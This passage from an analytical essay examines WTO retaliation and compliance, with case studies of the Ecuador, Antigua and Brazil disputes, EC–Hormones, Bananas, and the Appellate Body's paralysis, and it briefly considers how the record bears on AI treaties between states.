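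The extension soon came under strain. In late June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus for research and development, its largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked the American government to intervene. On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the Europeans had still not provided any details and that the loan risked violating the 2021 deal, according to *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026). An EU spokesperson replied that the EU remained "fully committed" to the deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). At the end of October the tariffs were still suspended.

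### What is retaliation supposed to achieve?

Tijmes found that WTO adjudicators say the purpose of retaliation is compliance, but calculate the amount as if the purpose were to restore a balance. Scholars disagree about which of these is the system's purpose, and some think it achieves neither.

In the battery example, suppose B's unlawful duty is worth $600 million a year to B's government and costs A $400 million. If retaliation is meant to make B comply, it has to cost B more than $600 million a year, whatever A's loss. Grossman and Sykes therefore find the equivalence standard "peculiar" as a tool of compliance, because it is based on the victim's loss rather than the violator's gain.

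They do give reasons why even a system that aims at compliance might limit retaliation. A violator's reputation may already suffer. Heavy sanctions are expensive for both sides, arbitrators sometimes make mistakes, and a threat is useless if it is too costly to carry out. These are good reasons for some limit, but they do not explain why the limit should equal the victim's loss.

Other scholars regard retaliation as the price of a breach. They think B should be free to keep the duty if it accepts a cost equal to A's loss. B would still have a net gain of $200 million, and A would be no worse off. Economists call this an efficient breach. A related argument is that governments make bolder promises if they know they can break one at a predictable price when they face political pressure at home.

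This reasoning comes from contract law, where the party that breaks a contract pays damages in cash. The winner of a WTO case normally gets no cash, and the tariffs it may raise instead also hurt its own importers and customers. Grossman and Sykes cite work by the economist Mostafa Beshkar showing that retaliation harms the violator more than it benefits the victim, so it can discourage breaches that would have left the two countries better off in total. The DSU's text also fits poorly with the idea that a country may breach if it accepts retaliation, because Article 22.1 describes retaliation as temporary and less preferable than full compliance.

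That leaves the restoration of balance, which fits the wording of Article 22.4 best. Spamann objects that arbitrators do not measure it, because lost trade is a poor guide to what a country has lost, and arbitrators define lost trade differently for the breach and for the retaliation. Spamann examined every ordinary award up to 2004 and concluded that the arbitrators had miscalculated lost trade so badly that the results were arbitrary. He suggests that they might have been splitting the difference between the two sides.

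Later awards do not fit that last suggestion very well. China's $3.579 billion was close to half of its request. But in US–Washing Machines, Korea received $84.81 million, when the midpoint was at least $355 million whatever figure the United States proposed. In the later Chinese case, the award was almost $200 million above the midpoint of about $447 million. The award in US–COOL was well below the midpoint. The newer awards seem to follow from their models, though Spamann's doubts about what the models should measure still apply.

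Grossman and Sykes asked what retaliation would have to look like to restore the victim's welfare. Their example is Brazil, a cotton exporter that suffers when American subsidies push down the world price. For a small fall in that price, dp\*, the change in Brazil's welfare is

dW = (αy − c − γsy′) dp\*

Here y is Brazil's cotton output, c its consumption, s its own subsidy per unit and y′ the response of output to price. The weights α and γ show how much the government cares about producers' profits and public revenue compared with consumers. If it cares about all three equally and pays no subsidy of its own, the expression simplifies to (y − c) dp\*, which is Brazil's cotton exports multiplied by the fall in price.

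Brazil can recover this loss by taxing American cars if the tariff forces American carmakers to lower their pre-tax prices. Suppose Brazil exports a million tons of cotton and the price falls by $100 a ton, so it loses $100 million. If it imports 200,000 American cars, it needs a tariff that lowers their pre-tax price by $500 each.

Arbitrators allow Brazil to block imports equal in value to its lost exports. Robert Howse and Robert Staiger had shown that matching the two values could roughly restore a country's welfare in a model with two countries and two goods. Grossman and Sykes extended the model and found that the method works only if American car exports respond to price exactly as strongly as Brazilian cotton exports do. They saw no reason to expect this of products the winning country picks for other purposes, such as political pressure.

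The usual 100 per cent tariffs generally harm the retaliating country as well, because a tariff that stops imports completely cannot make them cheaper. Grossman and Sykes would prefer lower tariffs that leave some trade in place. They admit that their method needs the weights α and γ, which nobody can observe, and conclude that their analysis gives "at least weak support" to the method that arbitrators already use. They therefore reply to Spamann only that counting lost trade, though crude, can come close to a real balance under restrictive assumptions.

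The prospective remedy is hard to reconcile with either compliance or an efficient price for breach. A government that repeals its measure just before the deadline faces no retaliation for the earlier breach, which trade lawyers call the "three-year free pass". Grossman and Sykes are not convinced by the possible defence that many disputes are honest disagreements about what the rules mean, and that governments should be able to have them decided without risking a penalty. Some of the American cotton subsidies were rather straightforward violations, and the United States kept one of the prohibited programmes for a year after its deadline. Congress had repealed that programme by the time Brazil's case reached the arbitrators, so Brazil could not retaliate over it.

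## Can a small economy make a large one comply?

The Brazilian tariff on American cars in Grossman and Sykes's example works only if it forces the carmakers to lower their prices. A small country's tariff hardly lowers the prices that exporters charge, because they can sell the same goods elsewhere.

The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda had 69,500 people in 2007, according to *The Antigua-United States*, a study of its gambling dispute with the United States. If Antigua put a 100 per cent tariff on American generators, the manufacturers would lose a few sales, but Antiguan hotels would have to pay double or find another supplier.

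### Cross-retaliation under Article 22.3

The DSU addresses this problem by allowing cross-retaliation, in which the winner retaliates in a different sector, or under a different agreement, from the one the loser breached. Under Article 22.3, the winner should first look to the sector of the breach. All goods count as one sector, while services fall into 11 sectors and intellectual property into categories such as copyright and patents. If the winner considers retaliation there not "practicable or effective", it may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. If that would not work either, and the circumstances are "serious enough", it may suspend obligations under another agreement. It has to give reasons and take into account the wider economic consequences.

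The arbitrators in Brazil's cotton case explained that retaliation is practicable if there is enough trade to retaliate against, and effective if it can induce compliance. It may be ineffective if it would hurt the country that won the case more than the country that lost. But the winner is not allowed to target patents merely because threatening them would work better than a tariff.

### Ecuador and the banana dispute

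Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, was the first country to win permission for cross-retaliation. In May 1999 the DSB adopted a ruling that the European Communities' revised banana rules still broke the agreements on goods and services. That November, Ecuador asked to impose $450 million a year in retaliation. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), Ecuador wanted to restrict European wholesalers and stop protecting European sound recordings, industrial designs and geographical indications (protected regional names, such as Champagne). It planned to spare the Netherlands and Denmark.

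Ecuador argued that the phrase "if that party considers" let the winning country choose which sector to retaliate in. Europe replied that Ecuador had to prove every step. The arbitrators rejected both positions. They decided to check whether Ecuador had looked at the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion, and Europe had to make an initial case that Ecuador had not done so. Ecuador also put the damage to its whole economy at $1 billion and asked the arbitrators to apply a multiplier. They refused to consider any amount above Ecuador's original request.

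In March 2000 WTO arbitrators limited Ecuador's retaliation against the European Communities to $201.6 million a year. They accepted that tariffs on European machinery and raw materials would hurt Ecuador's own producers, but were not persuaded that tariffs on consumer goods would do the same. Ecuador therefore had to retaliate first against consumer goods and wholesale services, and could suspend intellectual property rights only for the remaining amount.

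Ecuador never used the authorization. It reached an understanding with Europe in 2001, but the two sides kept disputing the banana tariff until Europe agreed in 2009 to cut it in stages for Latin American exporters. The United States had won the same case and was charging retaliatory tariffs on European goods by 2000, so it is hard to tell how much Ecuador's threat contributed to the 2001 understanding.

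### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua had an internet betting industry. In 2001 it had 93 licensed gambling companies with 1,900 employees, and only tourism employed more people. US federal laws prohibited such bets, although the United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers in its GATS commitments. American officials said they had never meant to include gambling.

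Antigua complained in March 2003. Two years later, the Appellate Body agreed that the commitment covered gambling. It also accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. But another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, so the United States lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to them. It had until 3 April 2006 to comply, and a compliance panel found in March 2007 that it had not.

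Antigua then asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation. *Antigua takes U.S. to task over online gambling* reported in 2007 that an American lawyer called this "patently excessive" and said it was several times Antigua's annual output.

The result depended on how the arbitrators assumed the United States would have complied. It could have complied by opening its whole market to remote gambling or by banning remote bets for everyone, including American companies. Both governments appeared to accept this, according to the award's notes, which Cho (2008) reproduces in *The WTO Arbitration Report*. Antigua based its claim on a fully open market, but the arbitrators assumed that the United States would have opened only remote betting on horse races.

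Poor data weakened Antigua's claim. The United States objected that Antigua's revenue figures might include bets from other countries, and the region's central bank explained that Antiguan law could not make gambling companies supply statistics. On 21 December 2007 the arbitrators capped retaliation at $21 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of the claim. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013), the arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate under TRIPS because it could restrict little trade in services without harming itself.

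Antigua waited five years before asking the DSB for the authorization, which it received on 28 January 2013. The authorization covers copyright, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets. Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute* reports that the American delegation warned that "government-authorized piracy" would put off foreign investors and make a settlement harder. Antigua answered that it was only doing what the rules allowed and was still working out a scheme.

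As another way to avoid complying, the United States began a GATS procedure in May 2007 to withdraw its gambling commitment. It agreed on compensation with every interested member except Antigua, which said the United States had offered it nothing in the talks. Antigua objected that a large economy should not be able to escape a ruling by rewriting its obligations afterwards.

*Bark But No Bite?* (New 2014) reported that Antigua had still not used its authorization in June 2014. Four years later its ambassador, Ronald Sanders, put the country's losses at $315 million and said that no American offer had reached 1 per cent of the damage. His figure equals 15 years at $21 million a year, so he seems to have counted from the first complaint in 2003, although WTO remedies run only from the end of the compliance period in 2006.

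In January 2025 Lionel Hurst, chief of staff to Antigua's prime minister, said a settlement might take almost another generation (Jamaica Observer, 2025). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026). USTR lists the dispute as pending.

### Why it is hard to suspend intellectual-property rights

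Ecuador and Antigua both had permission to let their citizens copy foreign works without paying. *Enforcing Trade Rules Without a Sheriff* (Vidigal and Coelho, 2025) names several obstacles that kept them from using that permission to obtain compensation or quick compliance.

One obstacle to retaliating under TRIPS is that many countries must also protect intellectual property under conventions administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The DSB can release a country from its TRIPS obligations, but the arbitrators in Ecuador's case declined to say whether using that release would break the other treaties.

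Intellectual property rights also belong to private owners, who may hold them under domestic law and can sue to defend them, so a government needs a statute that lets it suspend them. One product can involve owners from several countries. If a French label had recorded a Danish singer, Ecuador would have had to stop protecting the label while still protecting the singer.

The government must also keep the copying under the cap, which probably means licensing particular companies and counting what they sell. Suppose Antigua licensed a company to copy an American program that normally costs $100. If each copy counted as $100, the $21 million cap would allow 210,000 copies a year, or about three for every inhabitant. If the government counted only a lost royalty of $10 a copy, the cap would allow 2.1 million. Antigua could not easily export the copies its inhabitants didn't need, because other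 countries would still protect the American owner's rights. A company might also hesitate to invest in making copies, because its licence could end as soon as the United States complied.

### Brazil and American cotton

Brazil won its case against American cotton subsidies in March 2005, and the Appellate Body confirmed in 2008 that the United States had not complied. Brazil asked for about $2.5 billion in retaliation for the first year. On 31 August 2009 the arbitrators allowed it $147.3 million a year for subsidies that had depressed the price of cotton. For American export credit guarantees, they set a formula, as arbitrators had in the Byrd case. The formula gave $147.4 million for 2006.

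Brazil also wanted to retaliate against intellectual property. The arbitrators accepted that it could not reasonably tax most of the $18.7 billion of American goods it imported each year, even though that total was far more than it needed to cover $295 million of retaliation. They excluded machinery, components and other inputs, along with important consumer goods such as cars and books. They also excluded some categories, such as food and medicine, where the United States supplied more than 20 per cent of Brazil's imports.

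That left about $410 million of goods. Brazil could cross-retaliate only for amounts above this threshold, which would grow with trade. The arbitrators thought the circumstances serious enough to allow cross-retaliation because the subsidies gave American producers a lasting advantage. Grossman and Sykes accept the arbitrators' reading of the law but doubt how they applied it. Grossman and Sykes think it speculative that a tariff on any of these inputs would have harmed Brazil unduly, and call the 20 per cent line "quite arbitrary".

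Brazil soon passed the threshold under the formula. In March 2010 it calculated that it could impose $829 million in retaliation. It had to apply $591 million of that to goods and could apply the other $238 million to services or intellectual property.

Brazil had prepared for this. In February it had issued a measure, later converted into a statute, that allowed the government to suspend intellectual-property rights once the WTO authorized it. In March it published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. The list included cotton fabrics, cosmetics, household appliances and cars, although the arbitrators had allowed Brazil to treat cars as too important to tax. Brazil also opened a public consultation on measures against intellectual property, ranging from higher registration fees to the removal of patents on medicines and copyright in software.

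The two governments reached a deal on 6 April, the day before the tariffs were due. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year, equal to the fixed part of the award, into a fund that Brazil could spend only on training and technical assistance for cotton growers at home and in some other developing countries. The US government audited the fund. The United States also promised to limit its subsidies and to recognize the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina as free of certain livestock diseases, a recognition it granted that November.

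In October 2013 the United States stopped paying. That December, Brazil revived its plans to suspend intellectual-property rights. Two months later Congress passed a new farm law with further cotton subsidies, but Brazil still did not carry out the plans. The two governments settled in October 2014 for a final $300 million, about half of which covered the missed year. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate in the case and agreed not to challenge several of the new subsidies.

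Vidigal and Coelho put Brazil's total receipts at more than $1 billion, but the payments they describe come to about $800 million. Either way, the United States paid Brazil to accept some US subsidies instead of complying with the ruling.

### Why Brazil was paid and Antigua was not

In 2018 the American ambassador told the WTO that its rules did not provide for monetary payments to Antigua. That is correct, but the same rules had not stopped the United States from paying Brazil, so bargaining power must explain why it paid Brazil and not Antigua.

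Much of the difference came from the size of the threat. Brazil could retaliate by almost 40 times as much as Antigua, and most of the retaliation would have fallen on exporters of ordinary goods, who could lobby Congress. Vidigal and Coelho add that Brazil's economy was large enough to copy intellectual property on a meaningful scale and to withstand pressure from its owners. Brazil also had a law allowing the retaliation, a list of targets and a starting date, whereas Antigua was still designing a scheme five years after its award.

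The United States could also accept a settlement with Brazil more easily, because it could pay Brazil and keep much of its farm policy. In the dispute with Antigua, the United States was trying to withdraw the gambling commitment that Antigua wanted it to keep. This difference cannot fully explain the two outcomes, because Antigua has since been willing to take money.

Antigua also depends on the United States in ways that a WTO award does not change. Tourism generated more than half of its economic output when the dispute reached arbitration, and a third of the tourists were American. In November 2026 Prime Minister Gaston Browne said Antigua had changed its planned vote on a UN resolution about Cuba. The United States had warned that the vote might affect talks on visas for Antiguans, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *PM says Antigua changed Cuba embargo vote due to ongoing visa talks*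 (2026). The article does not connect the visa talks with the gambling case, but a government in that position has good reason not to start licensing copies of American films.

Three disputes are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. Even Brazil backed away from its second threat, though it later passed laws, in 2022 and 2025, that let it retaliate without WTO authorization.

### Countries that depend on foreign AI

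No WTO award has dealt with retaliation over AI, so applying these cases to it requires inference. A country that buys foreign chips and rents access to foreign models would be in a similar position to Brazil with its imported machinery, because a tariff on chips would make its own data centres more expensive. Under the reasoning in the cotton case, the country would have a good argument that retaliation against those goods was not effective.

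Suspending intellectual property protection might not help much with AI itself. A drug company can copy a medicine once the government stops enforcing the patent. But if a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are in a data centre abroad, suspending copyright or trade-secret protection does not give anyone access to them. Suspending chip patents is of little use to a country without an advanced chip factory. A small economy would probably do better to threaten to suspend protection for the other side's films, ordinary software or medicines, provided it had companies able to copy them.

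A small economy would also have to consider what the larger one could cut off. If local businesses and hospitals ran on a foreign AI model, the threat of losing access could far outweigh the award. Several small countries could retaliate together, as eight WTO members asked to do over the Byrd Amendment, but under the equivalence standard each could retaliate only for its own losses.

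## How often do states comply with WTO rulings, and why?

Few disputes get as far as Antigua's or Brazil's. In most, the losing government changes its policy or the two sides settle before the complainant asks to retaliate. Even so, estimates of how often losing governments comply range from under half to 95 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things.

### What the studies count

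*Beyond Retaliation* (Taylor, 2017) cites two of the high estimates of compliance. The trade lawyer William Davey found a compliance rate of 83 per cent for the WTO's first ten years. Valerie Hughes, who worked in WTO dispute settlement, put the rate between 85 and 95 per cent, "depending on when and how you count non-compliance".

Vidigal (2022), in *Remedies and Compliance*, estimates that over 90 per cent of disputes ended satisfactorily, inferring this from how few reached the last stage, arbitration over retaliation. By the end of 2019, panels had issued 205 original reports, but only 14 disputes had gone that far. A dissatisfied winner can always take a dispute to that stage, so Vidigal reasons that the other winners must have obtained compliance or an acceptable settlement.

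Vidigal and Coelho give similar totals. From 1996 to 2020, the DSB adopted 199 original panel reports and 36 compliance panel reports, and authorized retaliation 25 times. It authorized retaliation twice more in 2022. The 27 authorizations cover far fewer disputes, since eight members asked to retaliate over the Byrd Amendment alone. The totals show that a persistent winner could count on getting permission to retaliate and that most disputes ended without it, but not how many losers complied. A winner may stop pursuing a case because the trade barrier is gone, but also because it cannot afford another round of litigation or would hurt itself by retaliating.

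Taylor's own tally has the same weakness. Taylor uses the WTO's list of 530 disputes as of September 2017 and counts 88.5 per cent as resolved in some way that satisfied the complainant. But that figure includes the 27 per cent of disputes that never got past consultations, some of which date from 1995. The list recorded only 89 disputes, about 17 per cent, in which the loser had acted on a ruling.

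Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, examined what governments did after 158 adverse rulings between 1995 and 2015. They counted a government as compliant only if it tangibly changed its policy, usually by removing or modifying the trade barrier. Just under half complied by their deadline. Governments had an average of 335 days to comply, and those that changed their policies took an average of 485 days.

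| Losing member | Adverse rulings | Complied on time | Average days to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 26 (45%) | 527 |
| European Union | 28 | 7 (25%) | 379 |
| Canada | 11 | 6 (55%) | 739 |
| China | 10 | 7 (70%) | 314 |
| South Korea | 7 | 6 (86%) | 239 |
| Japan | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1,171 |
| India | 5 | 5 (100%) | 314 |

This is compatible with the high estimates, because a government that repeals its measure a year late still counts as compliant. However, Kucik and colleagues point out that Davey did not verify whether the new measures achieved compliance.

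A change in the law may also not restore any trade. In *Why Comply?*, a doctoral dissertation, Lauren Peritz estimated how much the disputing countries would have traded without the ruling, and counted the losing country as compliant only if actual trade rose above that level. By this test, compliance problems were "widespread". The test can detect when a government has rewritten its law but kept the barrier. But it can be too harsh, since customers who have found other suppliers may not return when a barrier is removed.

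These rates cover only the disputes that governments chose to bring. Kucik and colleagues note that governments adopted more than 12,000 protectionist policies from 2009 to 2020 but filed only 220 WTO disputes. Many of those policies may have been lawful, but nobody knows how many. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, found that the 36 least developed countries had together made only one request for consultations, a complaint by Bangladesh about Indian duties on batteries. A high rate of compliance with rulings is therefore weak evidence of how well members follow the rules when the country harmed is poor.

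### How a losing government buys time

Taylor studied 11 disputes in which the winner obtained permission to retaliate. The United States lost seven of them and the EU lost two.

The loser's most useful delaying tactic was to pass a new law that looked like compliance, which forced the winner to go before a compliance panel and often through another appeal. The United States did this over its export tax breaks, the Byrd Amendment, cotton subsidies and meat labels, and lost the compliance review each time. Losers also delayed through the arbitrations over the compliance deadline and the amount of retaliation. Taylor estimates that the compliance stage usually added two to four years before retaliation could start. Even a government that gave in could phase out the old measure slowly.

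The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body does little to speed up compliance. In 1999 the EU brought a case against part of the US Copyright Act, and a temporary settlement expired in 2004. In May 2016 the United States was still filing progress reports. That month's report, the 135th addendum, was one sentence promising to work with Congress and confer with the EU.

Reich counted 36 compliance panel reports from 1995 to 2016, and only three found full compliance. Winning governments choose which new measures to challenge, so this is not the failure rate for all losing governments. But Reich doubts that the losing governments had a serious legal argument in all the other 33 cases. Losing governments benefit from delay because WTO remedies do not cover past harm, and Reich adds that a reputation for stalling may also deter others from suing.

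Some of this litigation may be in good faith. Peritz argues in a later book, *Delivering on Promises*, that noncompliance is deliberate. In a review of the book, Theresa Squatrito replies that a government may use every legal step because the law is complex or because it sincerely thinks the ruling is wrong. That could explain some of the cases, though it is hard to attribute the American failures to honest error when the United States failed four times out of four.

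### EC–Hormones

The European Communities banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996 under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the ban was unlawful because the Europeans had not based it on a risk assessment, which the agreement required.

Europe could therefore comply either by lifting the ban or by producing the science to justify it. It began a risk assessment and kept the ban past the compliance deadline. In July 1999 arbitrators set the annual limits on retaliation at $116.8 million for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada, and both countries imposed tariffs.

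Four years later the EU passed a new law that continued the ban, said that new evidence supported the ban, and asked for the tariffs to end. The United States and Canada denied that the law complied and refused to start a compliance review. The DSU has no procedure for this situation, so in November 2004 the EU brought a new case against the retaliation itself.

That case took another four years. In October 2008 the Appellate Body decided that the two countries could keep retaliating until a ruling found the EU compliant, and that either side could ask for that ruling. The Appellate Body could not determine whether the new law complied with the agreement.

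The United States and the EU settled in May 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones. In return, the United States shortened its list of taxed products and promised not to rotate the tariffs onto other products. It removed the last tariffs in May 2011, and Canada removed its own in August.

Taylor finds no evidence that a decade of retaliation affected how quickly the EU dealt with the ban, which was still in force in 2017. The retaliation did give the EU a reason to offer a quota for beef raised without hormones, but ranchers who used hormones remained shut out. The quota also didn't satisfy everyone it was meant to help. When the US government asked at the end of 2016 whether it should bring the tariffs back, two beef industry groups said it should.

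In the foreword to Limenta's *WTO Retaliation* (2017), Michael Ewing-Chow calls settlements like this one problematic because governments often negotiate them in private and they may affect other members.

### The American complaint in EC–Bananas

In 1993 the Europeans adopted a common system of tariffs, quotas and import licences for bananas. It favoured fruit from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over fruit from Latin America. Chiquita, an American banana company, petitioned the US government under Section 301, and the United States brought a WTO case together with Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico. In 1997 the panel and the Appellate Body both found that the system broke the rules on goods, services and import licensing.

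The Europeans had until January 1999 to comply. Their revised banana system also broke WTO rules, and in April the arbitrators limited American retaliation to $191.4 million a year. The United States put 100 per cent tariffs on nine non-agricultural products from the European countries that still supported the system. British and French exporters suffered large losses.

In April 2001 the two sides reached an agreement under which the United States suspended its tariffs and the EU promised to replace its quotas with a simple tariff by 2006. Until then the EU could keep a modified version of the old system, which still broke GATT rules and needed waivers from the WTO's members. Vidigal counts this as a dispute in which the loser complied after retaliation.

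That is generous, because the United States requested another compliance panel in 2007, and in 2008 both the panel and the Appellate Body found that the EU's new system was still unlawful. The dispute ended only after the EU signed agreements with the Latin American exporters and the United States in 2010. The EU promised to keep a non-discriminatory tariff, with the last cut due in 2017.

The permitted retaliation was modest in both disputes, but it produced a partial change on bananas within two years and no change to the hormone ban. Taylor attributes the faster result on bananas to the choice of targets. The policies also differed, and a food-safety rule is probably harder to bargain away than a trade preference for former colonies. European governments also disagreed about bananas, and by 2005 seven of them, led by Germany, thought the planned tariff was too high.

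### Which explanations fit the evidence

If fear of retaliation makes governments comply, a losing state should be more likely to comply when its economy is small relative to the winner's. Kucik and colleagues found this pattern. In their basic model, a loser with 90 per cent of the two sides' combined GDP was about 35 percentage points less likely to comply on time than one with 10 per cent, other things being equal. But losers that sold a larger share of their exports to the winner were no more likely to comply, even though the winner could do them more damage.

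The disputes in which the WTO authorized retaliation suggest that it has some effect. Vidigal lists 16 such disputes up to June 2022. In six, the loser made a change that the winner accepted as compliance, three before any retaliation and three after it. Taylor concludes that the choice of targets matters more than the amount of retaliation. For example, when Europe retaliated over the American export tax breaks, it picked products from states that were important to President Bush's re-election.

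Reputation is harder to test. Bown (2004) discusses the embarrassment of being suspected of a violation as a possible motive for opening a market after a dispute. If embarrassment mattered much, governments might comply more often when more countries were watching. Kucik and colleagues found no relationship between compliance and the number of other members that joined a case as third parties. This is weak evidence, because third parties tend to join the more important disputes. Still, the EU took more than a decade to settle the banana dispute, even though 47 members made 971 statements about it at the WTO.

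Governments that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to avoid a feud. Canada and Brazil each won the right to retaliate over the other's aircraft subsidies, and neither used it. Repeated dealings can also produce more litigation. Taylor thinks the EU challenged the American export tax breaks when it did partly because the United States had been aggressive in the beef and bananas disputes.

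Some scholars put less weight on pressure. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) contrast the view that dispute settlement deters violations with the view that it helps governments understand complicated rules. If confusion were the main problem, more precise law should improve compliance. Kucik and colleagues found that compliance was lower when the Appellate Body extended an earlier interpretation to a new area of law. Their model predicts on-time compliance in 51 per cent of cases with no such extensions and 23 per cent with about seven. Governments may have resented obligations they thought they had never accepted. Alternatively, harder cases may have both needed more new reasoning and met more resistance, although the result held after controlling for the subject of the dispute and the decision to appeal.

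Domestic politics is a well-supported explanation for whether states comply. Peritz studied "veto points", the institutions and political factions that can block a change in policy. According to Squatrito, governments facing more veto points complied less often, and less trade recovered after the ruling. According to the dissertation, veto points also made disputes last longer, more so at the WTO than at the EU's court.

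A smaller study supports part of this. One of its authors writes on the blog Summary, Judgment that the United States was likely to comply when the president could act alone and unlikely to when other branches had to agree, though 37 cases were too few to be sure. In the larger sample of Kucik and colleagues, governments were 8 percentage points less likely to comply on time if the ruling concerned legislation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

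Compliance may depend on which political party governs as well as on institutions. Epstein, O'Halloran and Widsten (2009), in *Implementing the Agreement*, found that left-leaning governments in rich countries complied less. But their data cover 1970 to 2000, and most of that period falls under the GATT, when the losing state could veto a ruling.

Exporters who fear retaliation can lobby for compliance, as American farm groups did over meat labels. But according to the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin argues that a ruling also alerts the industries that would lose their protection. The outcome then depends on which side is stronger. Kucik and colleagues found that counting the firms on each side did not help them predict whether a government would comply.

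### When a state thinks its survival is at stake

None of these studies covers a rule that a government thought might determine whether it won a war or gained a lasting lead over its rivals. The average WTO dispute over goods concerns only about $66 million of trade, according to research that Kucik and colleagues cite. Even so, governments accepted years of retaliation to protect policies on food safety and former colonies. A government that expected a training run to keep it ahead of a military rival would have a much stronger reason to refuse to comply. A compliance rate of 90 per cent for trade rulings is therefore a poor guide to whether it would obey an AI rule.

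Suppose an AI treaty capped the size of training runs and a panel found that a state had exceeded the cap. If the state behaved like the governments in Taylor's cases, it would avoid openly refusing to comply. It could split its next run into several smaller ones, declare each under the limit, and wait for a compliance panel to disagree. Meanwhile, it could keep using the model it had already trained.

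A settlement would also be harder to reach in a dispute over AI rules. The EU could keep its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had something else to offer American ranchers. A state that fears a rival's AI system may not accept any trade benefit instead of the rival giving up the system.

The trade record is more encouraging for AI commitments that are easy to keep, such as a duty to report incidents or to test foreign and domestic models in the same way. It suggests that a government would comply more readily if an agency could correct the breach without new legislation. It also suggests that drafters should define terms such as "training run" precisely and agree on how to update them, because powerful states may reject a ruling that extends a vague term to a new technique.

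## What happens now that the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals?

The United States objected to how the Appellate Body interpreted trade agreements, and since December 2019 it has kept the body from hearing any appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the case by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members to hear it.

### How one member stopped the court

Under Article 17 of the DSU, the DSB appoints the Appellate Body's seven members for four years and can reappoint each once. These appointments need ordinary consensus, so one objection blocks them. The Uruguay Round negotiators did not extend reverse consensus to these decisions.

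During Donald Trump's first term as president, the United States refused to fill seats on the Appellate Body as they fell vacant. By 11 December 2019 the body had fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal, and its last member left a year later. The Biden administration and the second Trump administration also refused to fill the seats.

Panels kept working because, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, the choice of panellists does not need the consent of the whole membership.

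### The American complaints and the replies

Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints. The Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, and gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide. It also reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws and claimed its reports should count as precedent.

The complaint about precedent matters most, because precedent magnifies the effect of any mistake. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025), the American delegation objected to interpretations that depart from the agreed text and then bind later cases in practice. The best-known example is zeroing, the method behind the washing-machine duties. The anti-dumping agreement does not name zeroing, and several panels accepted some uses of it. The Appellate Body reversed them and told panels to follow its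 earlier rulings unless they had cogent reasons not to.

American officials say this amounts to making law. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the limits on WTO rulings protect the United States from rules that Congress has not approved. The delegation relied on Article 3.2 of the DSU, under which rulings may not add to or diminish members' rights and obligations.

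Some of these complaints are easy to confirm. For example, the two appeals in US–COOL took 98 and 171 days. The law on precedent is less clear, because Article 3.2 also describes dispute settlement as a source of security and predictability. Exporters get little of either if each panel can interpret the same words differently. Kucik and colleagues found that governments complied less with rulings that extended earlier interpretations, which suggests that such rulings provoke resistance but does not show that they were wrong.

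In October 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles to answer the American complaints. He restated the 90-day limit and wrote that rulings do not create precedent. RIS's *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System* recounts that the United States objected, so there was no consensus. American officials doubted that restating the rules would restrain the Appellate Body, which in their view had already ignored them.

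Other members also argue that the United States has no right to hold up appointments, whatever the merits of its complaints, because the DSU tells members to fill vacancies as they arise. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the DSB start filling the seats, and the United States again refused. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach by the Appellate Body between 2000 and 2019. The United States did not accept that the Appellate Body should operate while members were still discussing reform. Colombia replied that the talks were no reason to leave the seats empty.

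### How an appeal into the void blocks a case

An appeal into the void works because each step in the DSU depends on the one before:

1. Under Article 16.4, the DSB cannot consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete.
2. With nobody to hear it, the appeal is never complete. The report therefore stays unadopted and does not bind the loser.
3. The compliance period runs from adoption, so it never begins.
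4. The winner can ask to retaliate only after the compliance period ends. It never reaches the stage at which reverse consensus would guarantee approval.

The appeal needs no merit, since nobody is there to dismiss it. An appeal into the void lets the loser stop everything that follows the panel's report, but it does not let a respondent block the creation of the panel. *The World Trade Organization After Trump* (Howse, 2026) notes that respondents could do that under the GATT.

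### The ruling on American clean-energy tax credits

The dispute US–Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (DS623) shows how this works. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to renewable-energy projects. A project could earn a 10-percentage-point bonus if all its structural steel and iron and a minimum share of its manufactured components came from the United States. That share was 40 per cent before 2025 and rises to 55 per cent in 2027.

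China complained in March 2024. On 30 January 2026 a panel found that the bonus broke the national treatment rule and was a prohibited subsidy, because it depended on the use of domestic goods. The United States had not contested either violation and relied entirely on GATT Article XX(a), the exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that the bonus protected Americans' morals against Chinese practices such as forced labour, theft and unfair competition.

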